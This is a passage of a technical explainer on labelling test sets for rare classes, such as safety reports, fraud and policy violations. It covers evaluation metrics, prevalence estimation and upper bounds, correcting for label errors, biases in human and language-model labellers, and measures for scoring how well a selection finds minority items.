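# Finding rare-class examples when labelling a test set on a limited budget

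## Why rare classes matter when a model is tested

A classifier is a model that sorts items into classes, such as genuine and fraudulent card payments. To test one, people label a set of items by hand and compare the classifier's answers with their labels. This works well enough when the classes are of similar size. When the class that matters is rare, nearly all the labels go to other items, and few or none go to the kind the classifier is meant to catch. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, note that the class of interest often makes up 1% or less of a text collection, and that at 1%, labelling a thousand randomly chosen documents yields about ten examples of it.

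Suppose a company has collected 50,000 feedback messages from its customers, and 250 of them report a safety problem, such as a charger that overheats. The company uses a classifier to flag safety reports and wants to know how well it works. The 50,000 messages are the *test pool*, meaning all the unlabelled items on which the company could test the model, and N is the pool's size. The company can pay for 500 labels, which is its *annotation budget*, B. The 500 messages it chooses to label form the *labelled subset*. Safety reports are the *minority class*, the rare class of interest (which class to treat this way is a choice), and M, the number of its members in the pool, is 250. The *prevalence* of the class is M/N, here 0.5%.

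The company does not know that M is 250. If it draws its 500 messages at random, it will find two or three safety reports on average, and about one time in twelve it will find none.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

The classifier flags 1,000 messages, and 200 of these are safety reports. No company in this position has the true label of every message, but if it did, it could divide the pool as follows.

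| | Safety report | Ordinary message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 (true positives, TP) | 800 (false positives, FP) | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives, FN) | 48,950 (true negatives, TN) | 49,000 |
| Total | 250 | 49,750 | 50,000 |

False positives are false alarms, and false negatives are misses. The usual measures of performance all come from these four counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (TP + TN) / N = 49,150 / 50,000 = 98.3%.
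- Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the class: TP / (TP + FP) = 200 / 1,000 = 20%.
- Recall is the share of the class that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 200 / 250 = 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.32.

A classifier that never flags anything is right about all 49,750 ordinary messages. Its accuracy is 99.5%, more than a point higher than the real classifier's, yet it finds no safety reports. Accuracy gives every message the same weight, and 199 messages in 200 are ordinary. Precision and recall stay informative when one class is much larger than the other because they leave out the true negatives. F1 lies closer to the lower of the two than their ordinary average does (0.5 here), and it treats them as equally important, which they often are not.

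In *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) built a simple filter from ten words typical of toxic comments and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. A filter that removed nothing would have been 94.1% accurate. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but does not define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that it should mean precision and recall, since a platform could otherwise choose whichever measure makes it look best.

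Most classifiers produce a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold. Raising the threshold generally improves precision and lowers recall. The right threshold depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are, which varies a lot between uses.

### Fraud, moderation and user feedback

Few card payments are fraudulent. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), counts about 17.06 million fraudulent payments among the 111.05 billion made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area. That is 0.015%, or about one payment in 6,500. For remote payments, such as those made online, the rate was 0.068%. At the overall rate, a pool of 50,000 card payments would contain seven or eight frauds on average, and a random sample of 500 would usually contain none.

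On average, a missed card fraud cost €76 and a missed fraudulent credit transfer cost €2,155. Customers bore 38% of the card losses and around 85% of the credit transfer losses. A false alarm blocks or delays a genuine payment, and somebody has to sort it out. Because fraud is so rare, a classifier that caught every fraudulent card payment and wrongly flagged only one genuine payment in a thousand would still raise six or seven false alarms for each fraud.

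In content moderation, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence on Facebook of violent and graphic content at 0.20 to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, and of adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07 to 0.08%. Snap, which runs Snapchat, estimated that about one view in 10,000 in the second half of 2025 was of content that broke its rules. These figures are shares of views, so widely seen posts count for more, whereas M/N counts each item once.

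A miss leaves harmful material in front of people, and a false alarm silences someone who broke no rule. Wei and colleagues tie both to rights in EU law, the first to non-discrimination and the second to freedom of expression. How common false alarms appear also depends on the denominator. Meta reports that its enforcement precision averaged about 91% on Facebook at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly nine actions in a hundred were mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes wrongful removals in an earlier quarter as less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram. The two figures are compatible because the smaller one is a share of all content, including the many posts Meta never acted on, much as accuracy is a share of all items.

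The published shares are higher for user feedback. *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) reports that 601,257 of 18.63 million reviews, or 3.2%, were about privacy or security. A language model classified the reviews, so the count includes its false positives. Reports of physical danger are presumably rarer still. Messages that report an issue of any kind are not rare. In *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?* (2025), Jiang, Gu and colleagues read 10,000 messages from users of the Chinese platform WeChat and its sister services, and found that 5,550 reported an issue. They then trained a classifier on those messages and applied it to a year's feedback, some 50 million items. The share it marked as reporting an issue ranged from 11% to 67% across six services.

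The feedback messages that matter most are rare. Jiang and colleagues found severe faults that only a few users had reported, so missing a handful of messages can mean missing the fault. A false alarm takes only some reading time. At 20% precision, the invented company's staff read five flagged messages for each real safety report, which seems worthwhile if they learn about an overheating charger. The same precision would be indefensible in a system that deletes people's posts, because four in five deletions would be mistakes.

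### Why test labels are expensive

The company could label the whole pool if labels were cheap enough. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Label, Evaluate*, use a commercial price of two cents a label, at which 50,000 labels cost $1,000. But they also point out that medical or technical text often requires trained annotators, and that a test set needs far cleaner labels than a training set, which can absorb some noise. If a trained reader spends one minute on each message, the pool takes 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. It takes three times as much work if three people read every message so that a majority can settle disputes. The 500 messages in the budget take one reader just over eight hours.

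The rarer a class is, the more accurate its labels need to be. If annotators recognise every real safety report but also mislabel one ordinary message in a hundred as a safety report, they will label about seven or eight of 500 random messages as safety reports, and five of those will be ordinary. If their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the classifier will have flagged almost none of those five, and each one it didn't flag will count as a miss. A classifier with a true recall of 80% would then appear to have a recall of under 30%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% in the labelling makes about half of the measured violations false.

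People who search for something rare miss more of it, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) reports a field experiment on a platform where a crowd labels medical images. The experiment kept abnormal cells at 20% of the labelling work and varied their share among the items on which labellers received feedback. Balanced feedback, combined with asking labellers for probabilities, reduced misses. Redesigning the labelling task is therefore part of the remedy, and it takes effort but not necessarily more labels.

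Language models have made labelling cheaper. Dobi and colleagues report that at Pinterest, labelling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human review alone, at comparable quality. They still need policy specialists to label a reference set, and they keep checking the model against human judgment because the model, the content and the policy all change.

Labels go out of date for the same reasons. Meta's measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and the company attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow that altered how reviewers labelled the samples. A test set labelled before such a change follows the old standard. Content also changes at different speeds. Jiang and colleagues found that the topics of WeChat feedback stayed largely similar over a year, so a feedback test set may last longer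 than one for fraud, because fraudsters adapt.

### Finding rare items and estimating performance

With only 500 labels, the company has to decide whether to use them to find safety reports or to estimate the classifier's performance on the whole pool. It might want to find safety reports so that it can act on them or see how the classifier handles them.

Suppose it labels 500 of the 1,000 flagged messages, picked at random. It gets about 100 safety reports, forty times as many as a random draw of 500 from the whole pool would give. It also gets a good estimate of precision, since a random sample of flagged items is enough for that, as Wei and colleagues note. But it learns nothing about recall, because the classifier did not flag any of the 50 missed reports, so none of them can be in the labelled subset. Recall within that subset is 100%, as it would be for any classifier tested this way.

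A random sample of 500 from the whole pool, by contrast, estimates accuracy to within about one percentage point but gives the company only two or three safety reports to examine. That is far too few to estimate recall, which takes many more labels than accuracy does.

Enriching a test set with rare items can also distort precision. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests a payment-fraud detector on 16,140 transactions, of which 813 (5.04%) are fraudulent. The set contains every confirmed fraud and only a sample of the legitimate payments. The paper states that recall remains valid under this sampling but precision and F1 do not. In the feedback example, keeping all 250 safety reports and a random 4,750 of the ordinary messages would raise prevalence to 5%. Recall would still be 80%, but false alarms would fall from 800 to about 76. Precision would rise from 20% to 72% and F1 from 0.32 to 0.76, with no change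 to the classifier.

Jiang and colleagues' classifier reached 91% precision and 86% recall on a test set with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant messages, but that precision does not carry over to the full set of messages. The scores imply that it wrongly marked seven or eight of every hundred irrelevant messages as relevant. On WeChat-Work, a workplace service, it marked 10.94% of all messages as reporting an issue. If it erred at the same rate there, seven or eight of those eleven percentage points were false alarms, and its precision was around 30%. The error rate for that service may differ, since the test messages came from all six services.

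Keyword search, the obvious way to find rare items, introduces a bias that is hard to see from the results. Silcock and Löwe give the example of news about contraception, where articles that use the seemingly precise term "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives. A classifier tested on those articles would be scored only on that part of the coverage.

Purificato and colleagues score a selection of test items in two ways. They mainly study *active testing*, which means choosing the test items to label so that a few labels estimate performance well, so they measure the gap between the estimate from the labelled subset and the value on the full test set. They also count the minority items in the subset. A selection that favours some items can still support a sound estimate if every item had a known chance, above zero, of being chosen, because each label can then be weighted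 to correct for the unequal chances. Keyword search doesn't meet this condition, because a message without the keyword had no chance of being chosen.

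## Defining the minority class and counting its members

In the feedback example, safety reports are the minority class and M is 250. A real company must decide which class to treat as the minority, then estimate the size of that class from a few labels, some of them wrong.

### Which class to choose

Purificato and colleagues define the minority class as the one with the fewest items in the test set. This works on a benchmark, where every item already has a label, but nobody knows which class is smallest in a new pool until somebody has labelled it. A pilot, meaning a small random sample that the company labels first, reliably identifies the smallest class only if the classes differ a lot in size. Suppose the feedback also contains 150 legal threats. A pilot of 400 messages would contain 1.2 legal threats and two safety reports on average, and in about 44% of such pilots there would be at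 least as many legal threats as safety reports.

The smallest-class rule also returns a class when none is rare. Of the 18 datasets that Purificato and colleagues use, a set of film reviews is split 50/50 and a set of question-and-answer pairs 49/51, so the "minority" is about half the data. In a dataset that marks names in text, two classes tie for smallest at 0.05% each. The smallest class also may not be the class of interest. In the feedback pool, the rule would pick legal threats.

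Before labelling anything, a company can instead choose the class whose errors do the most harm, which is how safety reports were chosen. If that class turns out to be common, an ordinary random sample will do. Harm also varies within a class. A missed fraudulent credit transfer in Europe costs 28 times as much as a missed card fraud, so a test set of "fraud" made up mostly of card payments would be a poor guide to where the money is lost.

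Some projects care about several rare classes at once and treat every class below a threshold share as a minority. The result depends heavily on how finely the categories are divided. One of the 18 datasets sorts banking queries into 77 nearly equal classes of about 1.3% each. All 77 are minority classes at a threshold of 2%, and none is at 1%.

The rare examples may also be a subgroup of a common class. Suppose 10,000 of the feedback messages are billing complaints, and 40 of those come from customers charged twice because of a software fault. A classifier that missed all 40 would lose only 0.4 percentage points of recall on billing complaints, which nobody reading the figure would notice. To count such a subgroup, the company needs a rule that labellers can apply to a single message. It also needs to define the subgroup before the test, because anyone who searches the finished results for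 weak spots will find some small group on which the classifier did badly by chance.

For most purposes, it is sensible to choose the class where errors matter most, then write down its definition, then use a pilot to check that it is rare. The definition also affects the count, since deciding whether "the charger gets quite warm" is a safety report may change M more than any choice of statistical method.

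### Items, distinct items or views

The company must also decide whether copies count as separate reports. Suppose 60 of the 250 safety reports are copies of a single text that customers passed around, which leaves 191 distinct reports. If the classifier flags 200 of the 250, including all 60 copies, its recall is 80% over all reports but 141/191, or 74%, over distinct ones. Counting every copy makes sense for estimating workload, since staff have to deal with each one. Counting distinct reports is better for judging how many kinds of report the classifier can recognise, because the 60 copies amount to a single test.

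A platform that shows content to people may care about views. Dobi and colleagues define prevalence at Pinterest as the share of a day's views that went to content breaking a given policy:

prevalence by views = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

Here Cⱼ is the number of views that item j received that day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. If every Cⱼ were equal, the formula would give M/N. In practice views are very uneven, and the two counts can come apart, as in this invented case of a site with 10,000 posts and a million views a day:

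| | Violating posts | Share of posts | Views of violating posts | Share of views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.01% |
| Tuesday | 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |

On Tuesday one of the ten posts went viral, and people's exposure rose a hundredfold while the number of violating posts stayed the same. A measure by views also ignores posts that nobody saw. Dobi and colleagues found that a few heavily viewed posts can swing the daily estimate when violations are very rare, so they send specialists any such post that keeps turning up in the samples.

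Feedback messages have no views to speak of, so M and N count messages in what follows.

### Estimating M from a pilot

If a random pilot of n messages contains k safety reports, the natural estimate of M is N × k/n. Two reports in 400 labels give an estimate of 50,000 × 2/400 = 250. This matches the true figure by luck, and the company has no way of knowing that the estimate is correct.

Two hits in a sample of 400 give only a rough estimate of M. The exact 95% interval for the prevalence runs from about 0.06% to about 1.8%. At the lower limit, a sample of that size would contain two or more reports only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit it would contain two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Multiplying the limits by 50,000 gives a range for M from about 30 to about 900.

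A count at either end of the range would change the company's plans. If the pool contains 30 rare-class reports, even a perfect selection would fill less than a tenth of the budget. If it contains 900, a random sample of 500 would include about nine.

More labels narrow the range slowly, because the precision depends almost entirely on the number of reports found rather than the number of messages read. To know M to within a fifth, the company would need about 14,000 random labels, 28 times its budget. The 400-label pilot also leaves only 100 labels for everything else. A pilot that size is worthwhile mainly as a check on whether the class is rare, or as part of a design that reuses its labels to estimate performance.

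### Upper bounds for very rare classes

A pilot of 400 will contain no safety reports about 13% of the time. The estimate of M is then zero, which isn't credible, but the company can still calculate an upper bound. If the prevalence were above 0.92%, a sample of 400 would contain no safety reports less than 2.5% of the time, so M is probably below 460.

When prevalence is one in 10,000 or less, such a bound is often the only defensible figure. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook calculated one for each of hundreds of content policies. Facebook had about 1,000 labels a day for each policy and pooled at most 30 days of them, because a longer window would hide sudden rises in prevalence. For some policies, only one item in 100,000 was a violation.

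Their Bucketed-Beta-Binomial method starts from the scores that a classifier gives every item, and works as follows:

1. Divide the score range into K equal buckets, usually five to ten, and record the share of all items in each.
2. Give each bucket a starting belief about its violation rate. This takes the form of a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over shares between 0 and 1, with both of its parameters set to 1/K. Over all buckets, that amounts to having already seen one violating item and one harmless item.
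3. Update each bucket by adding its violating labels to the first parameter and its harmless labels to the second.
4. Add up the buckets' rates, each weighted by the bucket's share of all items. The result is a probability distribution for the overall prevalence, and the upper bound is the value that the prevalence has a 97.5% chance of not exceeding.

With a single bucket and no hits in 400 labels, the updated distribution is Beta(1, 401). Its 97.5% point is 0.92%, the same bound as before. Bootstrapping, which Facebook had used previously, draws new samples from the labelled items and measures how much the estimates vary. If none of the labelled items are violating, the new samples contain no violating items either, so the upper bound is zero.

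Torabi and colleagues compared the methods in simulations built on real score distributions. At a prevalence of three in 10,000, with 20,000 labels or fewer, bootstrapping gave upper bounds that were too low well over the intended 2.5% of the time. The bucketed bounds tended to be too high at those sizes, but with more labels they were too low about 2.5% of the time. For a policy with 26 violations in 10,000, the bucketed methods needed 50,000 labels and bootstrapping needed at least 100,000. The more common violation was harder to measure because its rate varied more from one score to another.

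Such a bound can still be very loose. If one item in 100,000 is a violation, a random sample of 30,000 usually contains none, and the bound comes out at about twelve in 100,000. The bound depends mostly on the number of labels, so it would barely change if a platform halved its violations.

### When the labels are wrong

All of this assumes correct labels. Let p be the true prevalence, r the labeller's sensitivity (the share of real members of the class that the labeller recognises) and f the labeller's false positive rate (the share of other items that the labeller wrongly puts in the class). Then the measured prevalence is

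measured prevalence = r × p + f × (1 − p)

In a pool of a million items with a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% finds 900 of the 1,000 real members and wrongly adds 999 of the other 999,000 items. The measured prevalence is 0.19% instead of 0.1%, and more than half of the items counted are false positives. This calculation is behind the Pinterest team's warning about false violations. The false positive rate has the larger effect because it applies to nearly the whole pool, whereas a sensitivity of 90% lowers the count by at most a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to reduce false positives first.

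Misses and false alarms can also cancel out. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a language model, Zephyr, whose labels put the share of hateful tweets at exactly the true 43.0%, although it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly marked 23.9% of the others. A researcher who checked only the total would have trusted the labels. The match was largely luck, because errors at these rates cancel out only when the true share is near 43%. If the true share were 1%, the formula gives a reported share of about 24%.

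### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Anyone who knows r and f can turn the formula round:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. Suppose a language model with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate labels the entire feedback pool and marks 275 messages (0.55%) as safety reports. The corrected share is (0.0055 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.5%, or 250 messages.

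The correction depends on f, which must itself be estimated. Suppose the company checked the model on 1,000 ordinary messages and found one false positive. The estimate of f is then 0.1%, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.56%. At the lower end, the corrected M is about 300. At the upper end, false positives alone would account for all 275 marks, and the corrected M is slightly negative. Reducing the error from this source to a tenth of M takes about 5,000 ordinary messages with known labels, ten times the company's budget.

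The correction therefore becomes unstable when f is close to the measured prevalence, as it is with rare classes, and when r is close to f, because the labels then hardly depend on the truth. Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected figure. They apply the correction once f exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or once the gap between the model's labels and human ones approaches the smallest change they need to detect. By that rule the company should correct its measured figure, since f is 18% of it, but it cannot afford to correct it well.

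The company can use fewer labels by having people read the 275 marked messages. If the readers are reliable, this removes all the false positives and leaves about 225 real safety reports. Dividing by the sensitivity r, which is 90%, gives 250 again, and r is the only error rate still in the calculation. If the company estimated r from 50 real safety reports, the resulting error in M would be about 12 messages. Those 50 must be a fair sample of the class, including reports that are hard to spot, and drawing such a sample is difficult.

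Dobi and colleagues estimate r and f on a checking set drawn in the same way as the items they measure, because labellers' accuracy varies with the content. Pinterest also keeps a reference set, described in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), that deliberately over-represents rare and borderline items. This set suits comparisons between labellers, but a false positive rate measured on it would probably be too high for everyday content, and the correction would then subtract too much.

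### People who search for rare things

The formula treats r and f as fixed properties of the labeller, but for human labellers they vary with how often the class appears.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study by the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one and 30% when 1% did. In a game where players looked for illegal items, they spotted 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to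 slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to wandering attention. If that is right, shorter sessions may help, though that is a guess.

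Other experiments found the opposite. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became scarce, participants began to call purple dots blue, even when they were warned, told to be consistent, or paid for being consistent. The same thing happened when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became scarce. Participants had to read and judge the proposals much as an annotator does.

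Rarity can make labellers too strict or too lenient, and Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to whether people learn that they were wrong. They had 51 people judge whether dots were blue while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. People became stricter and missed more blue dots when they got feedback after every dot, but became more lenient without it. The proposed explanation is that people with feedback notice their false alarms and call fewer dots blue, while people without it notice only that they seldom call a dot blue, and start to do so more often. Participants who did the feedback condition first stayed strict for a while afterwards.

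A labelling operation may thus count too few or too many members of the rare class. Crowd platforms often mix in items with known answers and tell labellers how they did, which would probably lead them to miss rare examples and count too few. A team that gets no feedback may instead stretch the definition and count too many. Both predictions extrapolate from judgements of dots, faces and short texts to real annotation work, and Epping and Caplin's experiments on images of blood cells support only the first. Crowd workers who got feedback missed more abnormal cells when few of the feedback items were abnormal. But in the laboratory data that Epping and Caplin reanalysed, students who got no feedback after the practice rounds also missed more abnormal cells as these became rarer. The students knew in advance how rare abnormal cells would be, which may have made them stricter, but their results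 still show that a lack of feedback does not reliably make labellers lenient.

At a prevalence of 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the abnormal cells, and majority voting made this worse. If each labeller recognises an abnormal cell with probability q, a majority of three recognises it with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is lower than q whenever q is below a half. The students found 48.9% of the abnormal cells, and at that value of q a majority of three would find just over 48%.

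Epping and Caplin propose asking labellers for probabilities, averaging them, and correcting the average using items with known answers. The correction assumes that the log-odds of the true probability are a linear function of the log-odds of the stated one, and fits the slope and intercept. In one condition of their field experiment, about three quarters of the images to which the crowd gave a probability of roughly a third were abnormal. A majority rule would have counted all of these as normal, but the correction reclassified many as abnormal. The crowd's miss rate fell to around 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. However, prevalence in that condition was 20%, and in a pool with 0.5% prevalence, a 3% false alarm rate would still produce far more false alarms than true positives.

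Labellers may therefore judge an enriched sample differently from a random one. A fifth of the 250 messages flagged by the company's classifier will be safety reports, while 250 random messages may contain perhaps one. Labellers who read the flagged messages first may then start to see danger in ordinary complaints, or they may overlook the one real report. The error rates measured on one part may not hold for the other. Shuffling the two parts together, so that labellers can't tell which part a message came from, at least ensures that every message is labelled under the same conditions.

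### Language models as labellers

A language model's label for an item depends on the other items in the prompt, so the rarity of a class can affect its labels even though the model does not get bored. This matters in practice because it is cheaper to put many items in one prompt.

Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had two models decide which of 6,642 scientific studies belonged in five literature reviews. The share that belonged ranged from 2.9% to 53% across the reviews. Telling the models the true share had little effect, and it changed none of Llama 3.3's 6,642 decisions when the studies came in batches of 20. Batching changed between 5.6% and 26.7% of Llama's decisions, depending on the review.

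Batching can inflate counts of rare items. In the four reviews where the relevant studies were a minority, it made Llama include more studies. In the review with 53 relevant studies among 1,812, it added a net 141 inclusions, well over twice the number of relevant studies. In the one balanced review, it made Llama include far fewer. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model drifts towards including a middling share of each batch, but they have only one balanced review and did not test the mechanism. GPT-5 mini was steadier and showed no such drift in the rarest classes.

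In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether verdicts change when the same items are put in different batches. With five small open models and batches of 25, a new random arrangement changed 11–22% of verdicts on harmful comments and on students' answers. The models' overall ability to rank items hardly changed, so an accuracy check would not have revealed these changes. On star ratings for reviews, an easier task, only 2.9–3.9% of decisions changed. Larger models were more consistent, with 6–15% of verdicts changing on the harder tasks.

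Xie and Alanwar model each verdict as whether a hidden score clears a threshold. Applied to a class of 0.5%, their formula implies that if the batch contributes 1% of the variation in scores, re-batching 50,000 messages changes about 80 verdicts. About 40 of the 250 messages marked as safety reports would drop out and 40 others would replace them, so M would look stable even though a sixth of the messages it counts had changed. Voting over several batches does not fully fix this. The majority verdict of 15 random batches still disagreed with one-at-a-time labelling on 8.4–17.8% of the harder decisions. Xie and Alanwar recommend labelling ambiguous items one per prompt and storing the shared instructions so that the model need not reprocess them, which recovers most of the savings from batching.

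### Repeated labels and adjudication

One precaution against these errors is to have several people label each item. At Pinterest, a majority of three human reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher on F1 than a single reviewer in two policy areas, measured against specialists' labels, and had fewer false positives in both. But if every message needed three labels, the company could label only 166 messages instead of 500, and at 0.5% prevalence more than four in ten samples of that size would contain no safety report.

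Repeated labels also show how far people agree, but raw agreement is misleading for rare classes. Suppose two labellers each mark five of 1,000 messages as safety reports and have only two in common. They agree on 99.4% of the messages, but on only two of the eight that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), and is about 0.4 here. Tian and colleagues use it to measure consistency, and compare labels with specialists' rulings to measure correctness. Labellers who agree with each other but contradict the specialists probably share a misreading of the policy, and adding more labellers like them would reinforce the error.

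It is more efficient to use the extra labels on the items marked positive, because errors there do the most damage when the class is rare. If a reader wrongly marks 1% of the ordinary messages, as in the earlier example, a specialist can remove nearly every false positive by re-reading only the seven or eight marked messages out of 500. Similarly, when its measured prevalence jumps, Pinterest labels the same items again and sends the positives with the most influence on the estimate to specialists before accepting the rise as genuine.

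If the specialist reviews only the messages that the first reader marked positive, the corrected count will leave out every positive the first reader missed. The company can check for this by also sending the specialist some of the unmarked messages. A random selection of these would be almost all ordinary, so it makes sense to favour messages that the first reader hesitated over or the classifier flagged. Recording each message's probability of being picked lets the company scale up the misses found to the whole sample.

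## Scoring how well a selection finds the minority class

Suppose a strategy picks the 500 messages that the company labels, and 40 of them turn out to be safety reports. To judge that result, the company needs to know how many reports there were to find, how many a random draw would have found, and whether the 40 differ from one another. The classifier's recall of 80% and F1 of 0.32 don't measure how good the selection is, because they stay the same whichever messages the company labels.

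### Measures built on the minority count

The simplest measure is the minority count, k, which is 40 here. Four others compare k with the budget or the pool:

- The hit rate, k/B, is the share of labels that went to the minority class: 40/500 = 8%. It suits a company that worries about its readers' time. Purificato and colleagues call it precision, which is easy to confuse with the classifier's precision.
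- Selection recall, k/M, is the share of the pool's minority items that the selection found: 40/250 = 16%. It suits a company that wants to find as many of the existing reports as it can.
- Enrichment, (k/B) / (M/N), is the hit rate divided by the prevalence: 8% / 0.5% = 16. The selection found 16 times as many reports as a random one would on average.
- Labels per item found, B/k, is the hit rate turned upside down: 500/40 = 12.5. People who screen medical literature call it the number needed to read. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* gives the example of a search that returns 1,000 records, 8 of them relevant, so that someone has to read 125 records for each relevant one.

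Some papers also combine the hit rate and selection recall into an F1 score for the selection. As with a classifier, F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × (k/B) × (k/M) / (k/B + k/M)

The numerator equals 2k²/(BM) and the denominator equals k(B + M)/(BM). Dividing one by the other leaves

F1 = 2k / (B + M)

which is 80/750 = 0.107 for the selection that found 40 reports.

When two strategies choose from the same pool with the same budget, B, M and N are the same for both. The hit rate, selection recall, enrichment and F1 are then all k multiplied by a constant, so they rank the strategies exactly as the raw count k does. Labels per item found gives the same ranking in reverse. An F1 score therefore adds nothing to a table of counts at a single budget, and winning on all of these measures is no stronger evidence than winning on one.

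| Measure | Formula | Random selection, on average | Selection that finds 40 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority count | k | 2.5 | 40 | 250 |
| Hit rate | k/B | 0.5% | 8% | 50% |
| Selection recall | k/M | 1% | 16% | 100% |
| Enrichment | (k/B) / (M/N) | 1 | 16 | 100 |
| F1 of the selection | 2k/(B + M) | 0.007 | 0.107 | 0.667 |
| Labels per item found | B/k | 200 | 12.5 | 2 |

The 200 in the bottom row is 500 divided by the average count of 2.5. Averaging B/k over several runs gives a different answer. For example, two runs that find one report and four reports have an average count of 2.5, but they use 500 and 125 labels per report, which average 312.5. B/k is also undefined for a run that finds nothing, so it is safer to average the counts and then divide.

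### What a random selection would find

The number of minority items in a random selection follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a finite pool without putting anything back. The chance of getting exactly k is

P(k) = C(M, k) × C(N − M, B − k) / C(N, B)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The mean is BM/N, and the variance is (BM/N) × (1 − M/N) × (N − B)/(N − 1). In the feedback example the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.6. About 8% of random draws contain no safety reports, 11% contain five or more, and a little over 1% contain seven or more.

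A count of 40 is therefore far beyond what luck would produce. A strategy that found five reports would have an enrichment of 2, but this would be weak evidence of a real improvement because about one random draw in nine does at least as well. Enrichment is noisy at this scale because each additional report raises it by 0.4.

### Comparing different budgets and pools

The measures begin to disagree when the budget changes. A perfect selection, which labels safety reports first and turns to ordinary messages only when there are no reports left, would score as follows:

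| Budget | Reports found | Hit rate | Selection recall | Enrichment | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 40% | 200 | 0.571 |
| 250 | 250 | 100% | 100% | 200 | 1 |
| 500 | 250 | 50% | 100% | 100 | 0.667 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 100% | 50 | 0.4 |

With a budget of B labels and M examples in the minority class, the highest F1 a selection can reach is 2 × min(B, M) / (B + M). This maximum is 1 when B equals M and lower otherwise. If the class has 250 examples, an F1 of 0.4 is the best possible result with 1,000 labels but a mediocre one with 250, so F1 scores at different budgets can't be compared directly.

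Dividing F1 by its maximum gives k / min(B, M), the number of minority items found as a share of the most the selection could have found. *BEIR* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, calls this quantity capped recall. In its example, a query has 500 relevant documents, so even a perfect list of 100 results has a recall of only 0.2. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies* instead reports ordinary recall alongside its highest achievable value. If 150 of 1,000 records are relevant and a reviewer screens 100, that value is 67%.

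Rescaling removes the ceiling effect, but the score still depends on the budget because the remaining items get harder to find. If a strategy finds 25 reports in its first 100 labels and 15 more in the next 400, its rescaled score drops from 25% to 16%, even though the company has more reports than before. Strategies are best compared at the same budget or by plotting k against the number of labels, as *AnchorAL* (Lesci and Vlachos, 2024) does for the first 1,000 labels of several text-classification tasks.

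Literature screeners have a measure for a different aim, which is finding nearly everything. Work saved over sampling, at 95% recall, is

WSS = 0.95 − i/N

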